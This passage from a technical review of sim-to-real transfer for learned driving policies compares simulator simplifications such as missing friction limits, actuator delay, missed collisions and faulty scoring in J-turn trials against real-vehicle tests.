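The first real run may have involved little sliding. At 40° per second, half a turn takes at least 4.5 seconds, while a car sliding sideways on dry asphalt at 5.6 m/s would stop in well under a second. The second run was faster, but its peak lateral acceleration was only about half of what a dry road allows. The tests therefore show that the real car could complete the reversal, but they provide little evidence of how well the simulator represents tyres at their limit.

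In the set of 98 runs, CARLA's lateral acceleration reached about 4.9 *g*, roughly five times what ordinary tyres can supply. Yet the simulated car's body hardly rolled, while the real car's body rolled about ten times as far under much weaker forces. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. Testing a policy in a more detailed simulator therefore won't always reveal whether the policy uses impossible motion. The simulator needs its own check, such as a limit on total acceleration.

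The friction results from those trials also need caution, because a simulator that produces 4.9 *g* can't reliably show the effect of losing a third of the grip. The share of acceptable J-turns was 20.1% at a friction coefficient of 0.9 and 22.6% at 0.6, so friction appeared to matter little. Starting the manoeuvre half a second after placing the car in the scene reduced the share to zero, probably because the suspension was still settling. The starting state was also the most important variation in the simulated drifting tests.

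Some aggressive manoeuvres do transfer. The skid-recovery policy that Ilie and colleagues trained with fitted tyres worked on their one-tenth-scale car. Suplin and Yechiel (2025), in *From Simulation to Reality*, report that a policy trained in simulation performed aggressive collision-avoidance manoeuvres in a real vehicle without further training and was competitive with established controllers.

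### Errors in driving and errors in scoring

Some simplifications change how a simulated car moves, while others only change how the simulator scores the result. To tell them apart, a researcher can correct one simplification and rerun the trained policy from the same starting positions. If only the score changes, the error was in the scoring, but if the cars' paths change, the policy has learned to drive with unrealistic vehicle dynamics.

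Adding a friction limit will change the path of a car that takes a bend too fast. Testing for collisions more often doesn't change the path, except to cut it short at the first newly detected contact if contact ends the episode. Finding missed collisions doesn't make a policy any worse on a real road, but it does mean that the published collision rate was too low.

Some simplifications, such as unlimited steering and braking commands, can both lower the measured collision rate and make the policy depend on motion that a real car can't produce.

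Scoring errors during training affect how the policy drives. If a simulator misses 12% of contacts, as in the right-angle crossings at 15 m/s, the average penalty is 12% lower than the designers intended. They could restore the average by raising the penalty by about 14%, provided that the policy hasn't learned to time its contacts so that the simulator misses them. Changing the collision penalty can't correct for a missing friction limit, because the policy would still learn the wrong vehicle response to its commands.

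Osiński and colleagues rewarded the simulated car for following straight lines between checkpoints, but in one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed the kerb. They noticed the mistake only when the real car drove in a similar way.

An inaccurate score can also lead engineers to choose the wrong policy. In the J-turn trials, the test software's built-in score counted 156 trials as successes, but the car both completed the turn during the manoeuvre and settled by the end in only 80 of them. The software also rejected 73 acceptable trials only because it registered collisions while resetting the scene, which contained nothing to hit. It gave its highest success rate, 54%, to a combination of switching points with which the car never completed the turn during the manoeuvre.

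### The simplifications compared

The table gives estimates of how much each simplification affects a policy in three settings. "Measured" means that a test on a real vehicle supports the estimate, and "inferred" means that the estimate is based on calculation, simulation or a test that changed several things at once.

| Simplification | Slow driving with a tracking controller | Direct control at urban speed | Near the grip limit |
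|---|---|---|---|
| No friction limit | small (measured) | large in fast bends (inferred) | large (inferred) |
| No delay or lag | small (measured) | large (inferred) | large for lag (measured on a small car), unknown for delay |
| No limit on abrupt commands | large in tight spaces (inferred) | moderate (inferred) | large (measured on small cars) |
| No mass, yaw inertia or load transfer | small (measured) | unknown | unknown |
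| Coarse timestep for motion (0.1 s) | small (inferred) | small (inferred) | unknown |
| Collisions missed between timesteps | mainly the score (inferred) | mainly the score (inferred) | unknown |
| No contact forces | depends on the collision penalty (inferred) | depends on the collision penalty (inferred) | unknown |

The three "measured" entries in the first column come from the Munich tests with a tracking controller. The policies in those tests were trained without tyre forces, delay or mass, yet the real vehicles followed the virtual ones to within centimetres on average. None of the three omissions can have mattered much there, unless their effects cancelled out. Because the simulator limited steering rate, the entry for abrupt commands is based instead on the calculation for tight manoeuvres at low speed.

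No entry in the second column is based on a clean measurement. Delay probably matters most on an ordinary dry road, because it affects every correction the car makes, while the friction limit affects only fast bends and hard evasive manoeuvres. Two results support this. The Munich vehicle oscillated without its controller, and the 100 kg robot often missed its target after training with instant steering. On a wet or icy road, friction may well matter most.

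Near the grip limit, the entry for friction is an inference. None of these studies trained a policy without a friction limit and then drove it there on a real car, though there is little doubt about what would happen. The entry for abrupt commands combines two findings on small cars, the faster laps with smoothed commands and the crashes of a policy that set wheel speed directly. Neither finding isolates the effect of a missing steering-rate limit.

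*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) argues that random variation helps with errors in the vehicle model and the sensors but doesn't remove timing problems in the software that runs the car. It recommends testing controllers with added delay, a lower command rate and the computing power they will have on the vehicle.

The effect of delay at urban speed would be one of the easiest open questions to test. A team could train two sets of policies that differ only in whether the simulator holds commands in a queue for 0.2 s, then drive them without a tracking controller on a closed track at 50 km/h. A car travels 2.8 m during that delay at this speed. Osiński and colleagues stayed at or below 30 km/h, and the Munich vehicles stayed at or below about 40 km/h.
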